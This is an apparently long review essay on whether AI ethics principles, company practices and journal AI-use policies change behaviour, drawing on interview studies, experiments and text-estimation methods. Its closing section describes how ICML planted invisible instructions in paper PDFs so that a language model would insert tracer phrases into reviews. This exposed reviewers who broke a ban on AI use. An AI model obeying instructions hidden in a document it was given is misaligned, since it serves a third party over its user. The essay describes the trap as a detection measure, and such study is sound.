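Without this machinery, Mittelstadt argued, words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide disagreements. People sincerely hold incompatible ideas of fairness, and these lead to different systems. Suppose a hospital promises that its sepsis alarm will be fair. That could mean that the alarm treats identical test results identically, or that it misses the same share of cases in every ethnic group. If the groups differ in how the disease shows up in their tests, the alarm may be unable to do both. The hospital's board can vote unanimously for fairness without noticing this conflict, which leaves the choice to whoever sets the alarm's threshold.

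Adding detail to principles doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Ethics as a service* (2021) cites an earlier review of tools and methods for putting AI principles into practice, which found that almost all of them were either too flexible, leaving room for ethics washing, or too strict to adapt to context.

Mittelstadt's comparison is persuasive about institutions, but it doesn't show that written codes are worthless. He accepts that medicine's standards have not prevented all negligence. He also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on codes of ethics and professional behaviour. It found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it. This is strong evidence against frameworks that aren't enforced and weaker evidence in favour of those that are.

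### Crowding out the larger questions

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) goes further than Mittelstadt. He calls AI principles meaningless because their terms are contested, isolated because the industry and its training courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He also thinks they do harm by taking money and people away from better work. He suggests working on the broader systems of oppression in which AI operates, and on narrower, concrete matters such as accuracy and auditing.

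Green (2021) argues in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that because almost nobody is against ethics, the real dispute is over what it includes and who gets to define it. He objects that the usual versions focus on individual engineers and product design. An institution that buys AI is most at risk of overlooking the question of whether to buy it. For example, a university committee that asks whether its exam-proctoring software is fair and transparent has already partly accepted that the university will film its students.

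Munn's point about wasted resources is plausible but hard to test, because it is unclear whether a librarian freed from the AI committee would audit a product or go back to cataloguing.

The vocabulary has also changed since these critics wrote. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, the case study of OpenAI, Wilfley and colleagues searched 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They found the word "ethics" or a variant in only 16. In 2024 the articles used "ethics" 7 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. They think the discussion has narrowed towards safety and risk. If they are right, language about safety can displace questions of justice as easily as language about ethics can, and a critic who looks only for ethics statements will miss this. But counting words can't show whether the company's conduct got better or worse.

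### Does the abuse of ethics discredit ethics?

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accuses some critics of "ethics bashing", which means dismissing moral reasoning because companies have misused the word "ethics". She finds three mistakes in their arguments. Some treat law and ethics as alternatives, although people who write and interpret laws make moral judgements all the time. Others equate ethics with the self-interested politics of corporate ethics boards. Still others contrast a narrow "ethics" with a broader "justice", although any serious ethics has to include justice.

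Surveillance is her example of what moral reasoning can add. Someone might object to it because people who feel watched censor themselves, because it leads to discrimination, or because covert monitoring fails to respect people as equals. These objections support different policies: the person worried about discrimination might accept surveillance with safeguards against biased results, while the person worried about respect might want to ban it. A committee that felt uneasy about a product but hadn't identified why would have trouble choosing between these policies.

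Bietti defends moral inquiry, but she concludes that companies' ethics efforts are "by and large wrong" and that morality itself requires effective laws and outside checks. A library could not use her argument to excuse a policy that its staff ignore. Her argument does answer part of Munn's complaint, though, because whether to buy a system at all is a moral question, and a framework can include that question, as the ALA's does by treating refusal as a proper outcome.

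### Do soft norms harden?

Another reply is that voluntary principles are an early stage of binding rules. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) acknowledges the worry that AI principles are toothless, but says they were playing a fundamental role in how EU and US regulation was developing and in how companies designed impact assessments. Mittelstadt also allows that the AI ethics approach could count as a success if it led to regulation with clear duties towards users.

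The history of medical ethics supports this reply only in part. Principles did become law and professional rules, but often after scandals in which people were injured or killed. Wagner saw the same danger in the Commission's plan. The Commission threatened stricter regulation without saying what would trigger it, so he thought the guidelines would become binding only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

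Institutions that buy AI can act faster than a legislature. A hospital that believes in transparency can put an audit clause into its next contract, if it has enough bargaining power. It is therefore fair to judge the claim that a framework is a first step by whether a contract, staff rule or law follows within a few years.

### When everyone means it

The remaining reply is that principles take on their meaning in use, so "gap" is the wrong word. Do-Ngoc and Carmel base this argument on a field where people's commitment was not in doubt. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems to combat human trafficking, including software developers, researchers, police and charity workers. Almost any of them could have signed a statement in favour of privacy and the prevention of harm, but they built and defended very different things.

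One interviewee's organisation had developed a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, or could find out about the conversation from the data it left behind. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. Another interviewee, who worked with intelligence from the dark web, wanted to combine as much data as possible because it could lead to a rescue, and described protecting data "at all costs" as a hindrance to the cause.

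Professional background also affected which problems people noticed. A data-driven investigator had little to say when the researchers asked whether demographic indicators might lead to profiling by nationality or race. Another interviewee, who also built tools for police and border agencies but had an academic background, raised biased training data and the blurred line between trafficking and smuggling. This person accepted that human rights justified limits on identifying individuals, even though the limits made investigations harder.

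Some interviewees had acted on their concerns. A team building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided against it because it judged the risk to workers too great. A researcher at an international organisation refused to share data about victims with law enforcement. The refusal held because the researcher's unit had a formal mandate for protection, without which others with the same concern might have had to argue the point each time.

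The interviewees were describing their own work, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not observe the systems in use or interview survivors. A sample of 14 also cannot show how common any of this is. Commercial pressure remained, and one interviewee from the corporate side said that revenue had to come first. But the interviews show that practice can vary widely among people who mean what they say, so a mismatch between a framework and conduct is weak evidence of bad faith.

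If principles gain their meaning in use, however, they may end up meaning whatever is convenient. The investigator and the chatbot's designers could each claim to be following a principle of protecting victims, and no one could prove either wrong from the principle alone. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that developers record the concerns they raised, the trade-offs they made and the alternatives they rejected. An outsider could then see how a team interpreted the principle and object to that interpretation.

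### Does the charge fit a library or a hospital?

Libraries don't sell AI, so they have little to gain from resisting regulation of AI products. Stricter rules for vendors would often help libraries, which could stop negotiating for basic information about how vendors handle data. Libraries may still be partly self-interested. The ARL's defence of existing copyright law, for example, also suits research libraries, which benefit from flexible rules. Hospitals have more to lose, since new laws could impose duties on them as deployers. Still, libraries and hospitals don't closely resemble a company using ethics to protect its product from legislators.

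Vagueness is a more serious problem for these frameworks. Hospitals have the duties that Mittelstadt found missing in AI development, and he allows that public institutions may carry an implicit commitment to public service. But these duties bind doctors and librarians, not the engineers who trained the model. A doctor who relies carelessly on a bad sepsis alarm may face a medical board, while the engineer who designed it probably has no professional licence that could be revoked.

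The worry about crowding out may fit deployers best. An institution's framework can make a vendor's product look respectable, even if nobody at the institution intends it to. Once a university's ethics committee has approved proctoring software, for example, the vendor can mention the approval to its next customer, and students who object to the cameras have to challenge the university's process as well as the product.

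### Decoupling without bad faith

Sociologists explained sincere but ineffective policies long before AI ethics. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects a responsible organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. These structures give the organisation legitimacy, which attracts resources and protects it from blame. Meyer and Rowan noted that companies need no-smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, regardless of whether anybody enforces them, and employ economists whose analyses reassure investors even if no one reads them.

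Formal structures cause trouble when they are applied to actual work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outside groups want incompatible things. A hospital that checked every ward against its AI policy would keep finding places where the policy slowed down urgent care, and it would have to change either the policy or the care. Checking less is easier, so the policy stays on the website, the wards carry on, and managers assume that their colleagues are behaving sensibly. This is decoupling, and Meyer and Rowan described the attitude that sustains it as a "logic of confidence and good faith".

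Ethics washing and decoupling can produce identical documents, but they need different remedies. A journalist who exposes a company's pretence may shame it into changing. Exposure does less for a hospital whose AI committee sincerely believes that the wards follow its policy; there, someone has to visit the wards and check. Decoupling is probably the better starting assumption for libraries, hospitals and universities, since it explains the missing follow-up without assuming a motive to pretend, which most of them lack.

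### Five tests for a document

It is hard to tell from a document whether its writers were sincere, but easier to tell whether they planned for conflicts between the framework and what the institution wanted. Wagner proposed six criteria for a serious ethical approach, including outside participation, independent oversight, transparent decisions and a clear statement of what happens when ethical commitments conflict with the law. The following five questions are blunter and suit an institution that mostly buys its AI.

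- **Does it name an owner?** If a whole library is responsible for reviewing AI products, each librarian can assume that a colleague is doing it.
- **Does it have a budget?** Staff hours count. A review that nobody has time to do will turn into a signature.
- **Can anyone use it to refuse?** Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019, but according to Munn it would have had no power to veto or halt a project. The researcher who withheld victims' data from the police had that power, thanks to the unit's mandate.
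- **Does it require a record of refusals?** A record is harder to fake than a promise, because it depends on what people did. If a committee has approved 40 products and never refused, delayed or restricted one, it may have been lucky in its vendors, but it should be able to show why.
- **Does it set a sanction?** The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites gives the reason. Codes without enforcement had no discernible effect.

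*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes one company's framework in enough detail to apply the tests. The company is a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, and it sells AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. Like a hospital or library, it relies on models it did not train. It is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In November 2025, eight of its staff held a workshop to turn 14 requirements of the EU's AI Act into practical tasks.

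| Test | What the startup had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | An AI governance officer with final responsibility for compliance | Pass |
| Budget | A 90-minute workshop for eight people, or 12 working hours, followed by tasks in the ordinary development queue | Partial pass |
| Power to refuse | None reported | Fail |
| Record of refusals | None reported, though staff ranked the tasks by impact and effort | Fail |
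| Sanction | None reported, and the Act's high-risk duties did not apply to its current products | Fail |

On this evidence, the framework could not have stopped the startup from doing anything its managers wanted to do. But it did help prompt the team to set up a logging system that lets engineers trace what the AI did when a customer reports an error, which also addresses one of the Act's requirements. The engineers had wanted one anyway. They were much less keen on formal risk management and technical documentation, which they placed in a part of their chart labelled "Money Pit". Seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

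The tests therefore show whether a framework could constrain staff or managers who would rather ignore it, but they don't predict whether it will change anything at all. This framework probably couldn't constrain them. Jarvers was both a researcher and the startup's governance officer, which gave him unusual access but also a reason to judge the workshop kindly.

The company had prepared for legal duties that did not yet apply to it, and its staff discussed the costs frankly, so "ethics washing" would be the wrong name for what he found. Decoupling is closer, because the startup already had its certificate before the workshop, but its AI governance existed mainly in the officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. A rule that no new feature could go live without the officer's approval would have let the officer use the framework to block features, and within a year the startup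 would have had a record to inspect.

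## What do studies inside companies show about principles and practice?

Researchers have now studied many other companies that build AI, which gives better evidence of what usually happens than one startup can. Deng and colleagues collected 161 papers, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who work on AI in industry. The papers concern "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar matters. They are relevant to libraries and hospitals because staff at vendors and model developers decide whether to act on a customer's complaint.

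The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases and several others, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they are insiders who know the field well.

### What changed after about 2023

Deng and colleagues found that studies published since about 2023 describe noticeably different habits from earlier ones.

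| | Earlier studies | Studies since about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work | Developers outside ethics roles could explain why these mattered |
| Fairness testing (checking whether a system works worse for some groups) | Individuals did it informally, often after a public complaint | Some teams had regular procedures and looked for bias before building the model |
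| Documentation | Patchy or missing | Some staff had it among their performance targets |
| Software for checking fairness | Many developers had never heard of it | Many used it and adapted it to their own products |

Companies also seem to have more jobs dedicated to responsible AI. Earlier studies mostly described enthusiasts who did this work on their own initiative, and one found that developers had discovered biases "by happenstance". Later studies describe ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers hired for the work, as well as committees that oversee products across departments.

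Donig gives a less encouraging account of those jobs in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*. Ethics positions, such as AI ethicists and algorithm auditors, fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs came to dominate. These are shares of a changing total, so they don't show how many ethicists lost their jobs. Both accounts could be right if companies hired more people for this work but wanted compliance staff instead of ethicists. That would still be a loss, because an ethicist might also ask whether the company should build a product, not mainly whether it meets the rules, as a compliance officer does.

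The trend in the table comes from comparing papers that studied different people, which weakens the evidence for it. Some of the recent papers recruited specialists in AI fairness, who are likely to have procedures for testing it. If one researcher interviewed ordinary programmers in 2020 and another interviewed fairness specialists in 2025, testing would appear to have spread even if no company had changed.

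A study by Vaast, one of the 161, avoids part of this problem. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and interviewed them again in 2023, when they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Awareness therefore probably did grow, but the growth in testing is less certain because it depends more on comparisons between different groups of people.

### Training, tools and time

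More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, including some who were employed to do it. Many of the examples involve fairness software, which usually offers several mathematical measures of fairness. These measures can conflict, as they might for a hospital's sepsis alarm. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every measure without understanding what each one meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

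In another study, from 2022, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the data on people's sex. This often fails, because a model can infer sex from other details, such as job titles. Deleting the data also makes it harder to check whether the model works worse for women.

A second problem, which more than 100 papers mention, is that guidelines and tools don't fit the work. A bank may face legal limits on collecting the demographic data that a fairness test needs. A team building a chatbot worries about invented answers and emotional manipulation, but most fairness software was designed for systems that sort cases into categories, such as loans to approve or reject. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations were still struggling to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, mainly because the guidelines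 did not correspond to particular stages of development.

This finding supports writing frameworks for particular sectors, but these can still be too general to use, as are the health frameworks that call for validation without explaining how to do it. Detailed alternatives are also rare in industry. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a new tool or method for a particular application, field or stage of development.

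The most common complaint, found in nearly all the papers, is a lack of support from the organisation. Responsible AI teams were short of staff and had to work to product teams' timetables and budgets. Some practitioners said they had time only for a superficial check for bias, although they knew how to do a deeper one. Startups found it hardest to spare anyone. Many practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, and some colleagues avoided responsible AI work because other projects had more resources.

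### Advice without authority

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues looked more closely at how a company can employ ethics staff and still ignore them. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and attended about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars.

Product teams told the ethics staff they were happy to help, but product managers controlled the time and money and mainly wanted to launch on schedule. Ethics staff could recommend a change but could not require one before launch. Teams often consulted them only after training the model, when a major change would cause the most delay. The ethics staff interviewed had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily.

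The companies' reliance on numerical targets made this harder. One interviewee had been an intern at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he saw no proof that strong while he was there. When interviewees recommended fairness software, engineers wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody had an answer.

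Frequent reorganisations also caused problems. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff without formal authority depend on personal relationships, and a reorganisation can separate them from allies they spent time winning over.

Some interviewees found ways around these obstacles. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product". A system could therefore improve without anyone on the product team thinking about the company's AI principles, and a researcher who counted only formal ethics reviews would miss the improvement. Others gave up, including a man who left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to stop a launch, with no protection if they resented it.

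Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The people who did talk may have been unusually frustrated. Their accounts show how a company can sideline an ethics team, but not what share of companies do so. An interview with someone outside the field, a director at a large technology company, supports their accounts. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface", although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

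The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. The researchers call the result "compliance theatre", meaning that an organisation signals an ethical commitment but doesn't consistently act on it.

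Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concluded that more intensive training for individual engineers would not make the difference, because they already know and care. Her conclusion can still be consistent with the 120 papers that report missing expertise if noticing a problem takes less skill than measuring or fixing it. An engineer may see that a recruitment tool keeps rejecting older applicants but not know which statistical test to run, or not have time to run it.

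The Manchester interviews also have limits as evidence. The university's announcement doesn't give the number of engineers interviewed, and a larger survey is still to come. Engineers also look good when they say that they know what is right and that their employers prevent it, so their managers' accounts would be a useful check.

### Does a code change what developers decide?

Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, which cannot easily isolate the effect of a framework. The interview studies had 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 papers, and three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about what they are doing. Only two used controlled experiments.

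The best-known experiment on the question predates most of this research. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM's code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions developers had posted online, an earlier study of business ethics or news stories. In one, a developer had to choose between copying the company's code onto a personal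 drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a critical evaluation of AI guidelines, called these results "disillusioning" and cited them as evidence that such guidelines have little effect.

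The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement of good intentions. That is useful to know about frameworks, but the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned ethics.

The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In a dilemma about collecting users' data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code (29 of 49) chose one of the two actions, compared with 46% of those who did not (26 of 56). Chance could easily produce a 13-point gap in groups this size, but so could a real effect. The participants were only predicting their own behaviour, without the deadlines or impatient managers that the interview studies found to matter most.

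Earlier experiments and surveys had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cited suggests that differences in enforcement may explain the variation. No one seems to have directly replicated the ACM experiment.

One dilemma in the experiment resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars contained software that reduced pollution only during official tests. Of the 63 students, 19 recognised the story, and none of them said they would build such software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build it. The experiment did not randomly assign students to know the story, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, this side result may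 be more useful to people who write frameworks than the main one, and it would be easy to test whether a policy works better with a real case attached to each rule.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that measured how software behaved rather than what its programmers said they would do. About 400 AI engineers each built a program to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics. They then compared 8.2 million predictions with the actual mathematics results of 20,000 people.

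Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives. A framework that gets engineers better data may therefore do more good than one that only contains instructions to be fair. But neither experiment tested a company's own framework over months or years, with managers who enforced it.

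### Where practice did change

Regulation, incentives and the authority to delay a launch come up repeatedly, either in accounts of companies that changed what they did or in practitioners' explanations of why their own companies did not. The evidence for all three is mostly testimony.

Of the influences on practice, regulation has the widest support in these studies. Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and many said they had learned about it through the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Privacy came first in four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, probably because it had the strongest laws protecting it. Staff also used the risk of breaking a law to win money and attention from managers, and companies sometimes wrote policies and created jobs before a law took effect.

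Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) report similar evidence in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. In August and September 2024, they surveyed 414 people in 43 countries about their knowledge of AI ethics and how they applied it. Respondents included managers, developers, testers, researchers and security staff. Familiarity with government initiatives on AI, particularly the EU's AI Act, predicted familiarity with ethical principles better than anything else they measured.

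This doesn't prove that the Act taught anyone the principles, because people interested in AI ethics will probably read about both. The researchers recruited participants through a paid survey platform and online forums, and about three-quarters lived in North America or Europe, so the 43 countries are not equally represented. The survey also relied on self-reports, so it can show who knows about the principles and who says they use them, but not whether their products are any fairer.

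Some practitioners would welcome more regulation. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), and several wanted common standards because each company was choosing its own definition of fairness. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief based on their interviews, Ali, Christin and colleagues argued that regulation could give leaders a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect staff who raise problems.

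A law can also produce paperwork and little else. Deng and colleagues point to research on anti-discrimination law in the United States, where companies set up formal procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith even when the companies' practices stayed the same. They see signs of this in AI, where some organisations in finance, recruitment and health care formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

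Incentives can come from inside a company or from its customers. In some companies, documentation improved after managers began judging staff on it. Ali and colleagues interviewed an ethics worker who had been advised that if the chief executive put ethics among the company's main targets, it "would have just changed everything". Two recent studies in the review found that work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly wanted it. This is encouraging for libraries and hospitals, which are the customers, although a large vendor may pay little attention to one small library. Arguments from profit have a drawback, however, because some companies adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business and dropped the subject elsewhere.

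The evidence on authority is mostly about what happens without it. Interviewees who could not delay a launch said teams ignored them, and they believed a required early review would help. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out. Some companies have created review boards for algorithms, but Deng and colleagues found these were fairly rare and often lacked clear authority or resources. A board with the power to stop a product would plausibly change more products than one that can only advise, but nobody has shown this by comparing the two. Such a comparison could also mislead, because a company willing to grant that power may already be more careful than its competitors.

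### Builders and buyers

These findings are more about companies that build AI than institutions that buy it. Deng and colleagues excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers, academic researchers or the people who use AI systems, so the 161 papers they reviewed contain little about librarians who test search assistants or nurses who override alarms.

About 80% of the reviewed papers (130 of 161) included participants in the United States, although the review elsewhere gives a US figure of 38% without explaining the difference. Only nine papers included participants in Asia. Most examined older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications, rather than the language models that many institutions now buy. The review's August 2025 cut-off is also old for such a fast-moving field.

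The recent papers that do discuss generative AI report that when several companies contribute to one product, each sees only part of it. The model developer may not know how people use the finished product, and the company selling it may know little about how the model was trained. To check a system for bias, one company may need data that another holds. Even a vendor with an excellent ethics team could therefore be unable to explain why its product treats one group of readers worse.

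There is less research on organisations that use AI, but the Institute of Business Ethics and its partner Acteon have interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how their organisations help staff use generative AI responsibly, according to CHECKpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026). Many said their organisations put too little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI output. Some described workplaces where adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly.

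Cambridge Network's *New research*, another announcement of the study, describes three tensions that the leaders were trying to manage. One is between approving a technology and holding people accountable for using it. For example, once a hospital has approved a chatbot, a doctor might stop checking its answers, assuming that somebody already has. The other two are between enabling staff and controlling them, and between efficiency and workplace culture.

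The announcements don't include the number of leaders who took part, and senior people are poorly placed to describe their staff's daily work. Some of the leaders admitted that their organisations had no clear way to find out how individuals were using AI, so they could not tell whether anybody was following the principles.

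## Do journals' and universities' rules on AI use change what people do?

Academic publishing is easier to study than most workplaces because researchers can check papers and peer reviews for signs of AI. Publishers have also been quick to write rules. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that AI cannot be an author and that human authors must declare their use of it.

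### Journals with and without a policy

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined whether journals' rules on AI use make a difference. They covered 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, they collected each journal's rules for authors, had two language models classify them, and settled the models' disagreements by hand.

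| Rule for authors | Journals |
|---|---|
| AI allowed, disclosure required | 3,556 |
| No policy found | 1,529 |
| AI banned | 27 |
| AI allowed, disclosure not required | 2 |

About 70% of the journals had a policy, and nearly all the policies allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it. By October 2025, almost 800 more journals required disclosure.

The share of AI text began to rise in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. It grew at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy, and He and Bu found no statistically significant difference between the two. The same was true within each broad field, and in both English-speaking and other countries.

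He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%.

### How to estimate AI text in a group of papers

He and Bu estimated the share of AI text across large groups of papers, without trying to decide which papers contained it. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to more than a million papers.

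The method relies on the fact that language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 1% of sentences written by people and 11% of sentences written by AI. If it appears in 3% of sentences in a new batch of papers, the simplest explanation is that AI wrote about a fifth of them, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 11% is 3%. (These figures are invented.)

The real method does this with many words at once. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, give the formula. The researcher looks for the value of α, the share of AI text, that makes this sum as large as possible:

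L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a sentence, P(xᵢ) is the probability of its words if a person wrote it, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability if a language model did. He and Bu applied the method to the adjectives in abstracts.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on batches of text with a known share of AI text, and its estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. It also gave low estimates for papers from before ChatGPT. For computer science abstracts, the estimate rose from 2.4% in November 2022 to 22.5% by September 2024.

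The method can't show how the AI text is spread across the papers. A share of 20% could mean that AI wrote a fifth of the abstracts entirely, or that it rewrote a fifth of the sentences in every abstract. The method also can't distinguish polishing, which most journals allow, from ghostwriting, which many would not.

### A weak test of the policies

Most of the journal policies that He and Bu studied were not meant to curb AI-assisted writing, although their paper's title says the policies failed to curb it. Among the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so AI text could still have grown just as fast if every author had obeyed the rules. A ban would be a better test of whether rules change what authors do, but only 27 journals had one.

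He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that wrote its first AI rule in December 2024 counted as having a policy for the whole period, including the two years when its authors had no rule. Some journals that adopted a rule during 2025 counted as having none. These errors make the groups more alike than they should be, so a real effect would be harder to see. Papers can also appear months after they are submitted, which hides the effect of recent policies.

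Even with the dates, the journals without a policy would be an imperfect comparison group. Authors often finish a draft before they choose a journal, and a paper that one journal rejects usually goes to another. An author who starts avoiding or declaring AI because of one journal's rule may also do so when submitting to others.

He and Bu acknowledge most of these problems and say that their results do not necessarily mean the policies are ineffective. The study is good evidence that journal policies did not noticeably hold back AI-assisted writing, but much weaker evidence about whether a strict, well-publicised rule could.

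### Do authors disclose?

Disclosure is a fairer test because most of the policies ask for it. The share of papers with a disclosure statement rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, and He and Bu think the policies may be persuading some authors to be more open. But about two-thirds of the 76 statements appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is no obvious sign that authors disclosed more where they had to.

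He and Bu compared the 0.43% of papers that disclosed AI use with their estimate of AI text and got a ratio of about 40 to 1. They interpreted this as one disclosure for every 40 papers that showed signs of AI, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported it the same way. However, the ratio divides a share of text by a share of papers. It implies that AI wrote about 17% of the text. The number of papers with AI text for each disclosure could therefore be anywhere from about 40, if AI wrote 17% of papers entirely and none of the rest, to more than 230, if it wrote 17% of every paper.

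Neither figure would be a count of rule violations, because almost a third of the journals had no policy and some publishers exempt light editing. He and Bu also looked for statements only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals collect them in a cover letter or an online form that readers never see.

Journals that question authors directly get more declarations. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has required authors to answer questions about AI since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that 2.7% of 82,829 submitted manuscripts included a declaration of AI use, and that the monthly figure rose from 1.6% to 4.2% between September 2023 and May 2025. Actual use is probably still much higher. At the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals, a detector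 flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 for AI-generated text. Fewer than 25% of AACR authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it, according to infoDOCKET's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025).

Authors have several reasons not to disclose AI use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites research in which people judged colleagues who used AI to be less competent and less motivated, and an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often could not remember a week later which ideas had been their own. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would call a failure to disclose "a lie". He wants publishers to drop exemptions such as the one for "light editing", because nobody knows where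 light editing ends.

A better form may make disclosure statements less vague. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one that takes authors through their use of AI step by step and then drafts a statement. The 31 authors who tried it produced longer and more complete statements than they wrote unaided, and felt no less comfortable about disclosing. But these authors had already agreed to write a statement, so the trial doesn't show whether the form would lead reluctant authors to write one.

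### A ban with a trap

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a stricter approach in 2026. Large computer science conferences review full papers much as journals do, and ICML had 24,661 submissions. It had two rules for peer reviewers, a conservative one that banned language models at every stage of reviewing and a permissive one that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML assigned the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule, and it warned reviewers that it might reject their own papers if they broke their assigned rule.

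The organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of each paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how this worked:

1. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They added text to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases usually came too.
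4. The organisers searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

The search caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted these reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the search had flagged more than half of their reviews.

ICML gave the heaviest penalty to reviewers who were also authors. It requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 reviewers had been nominated this way. ICML rejected the 497 papers they had been nominated for, about 2% of all submissions.

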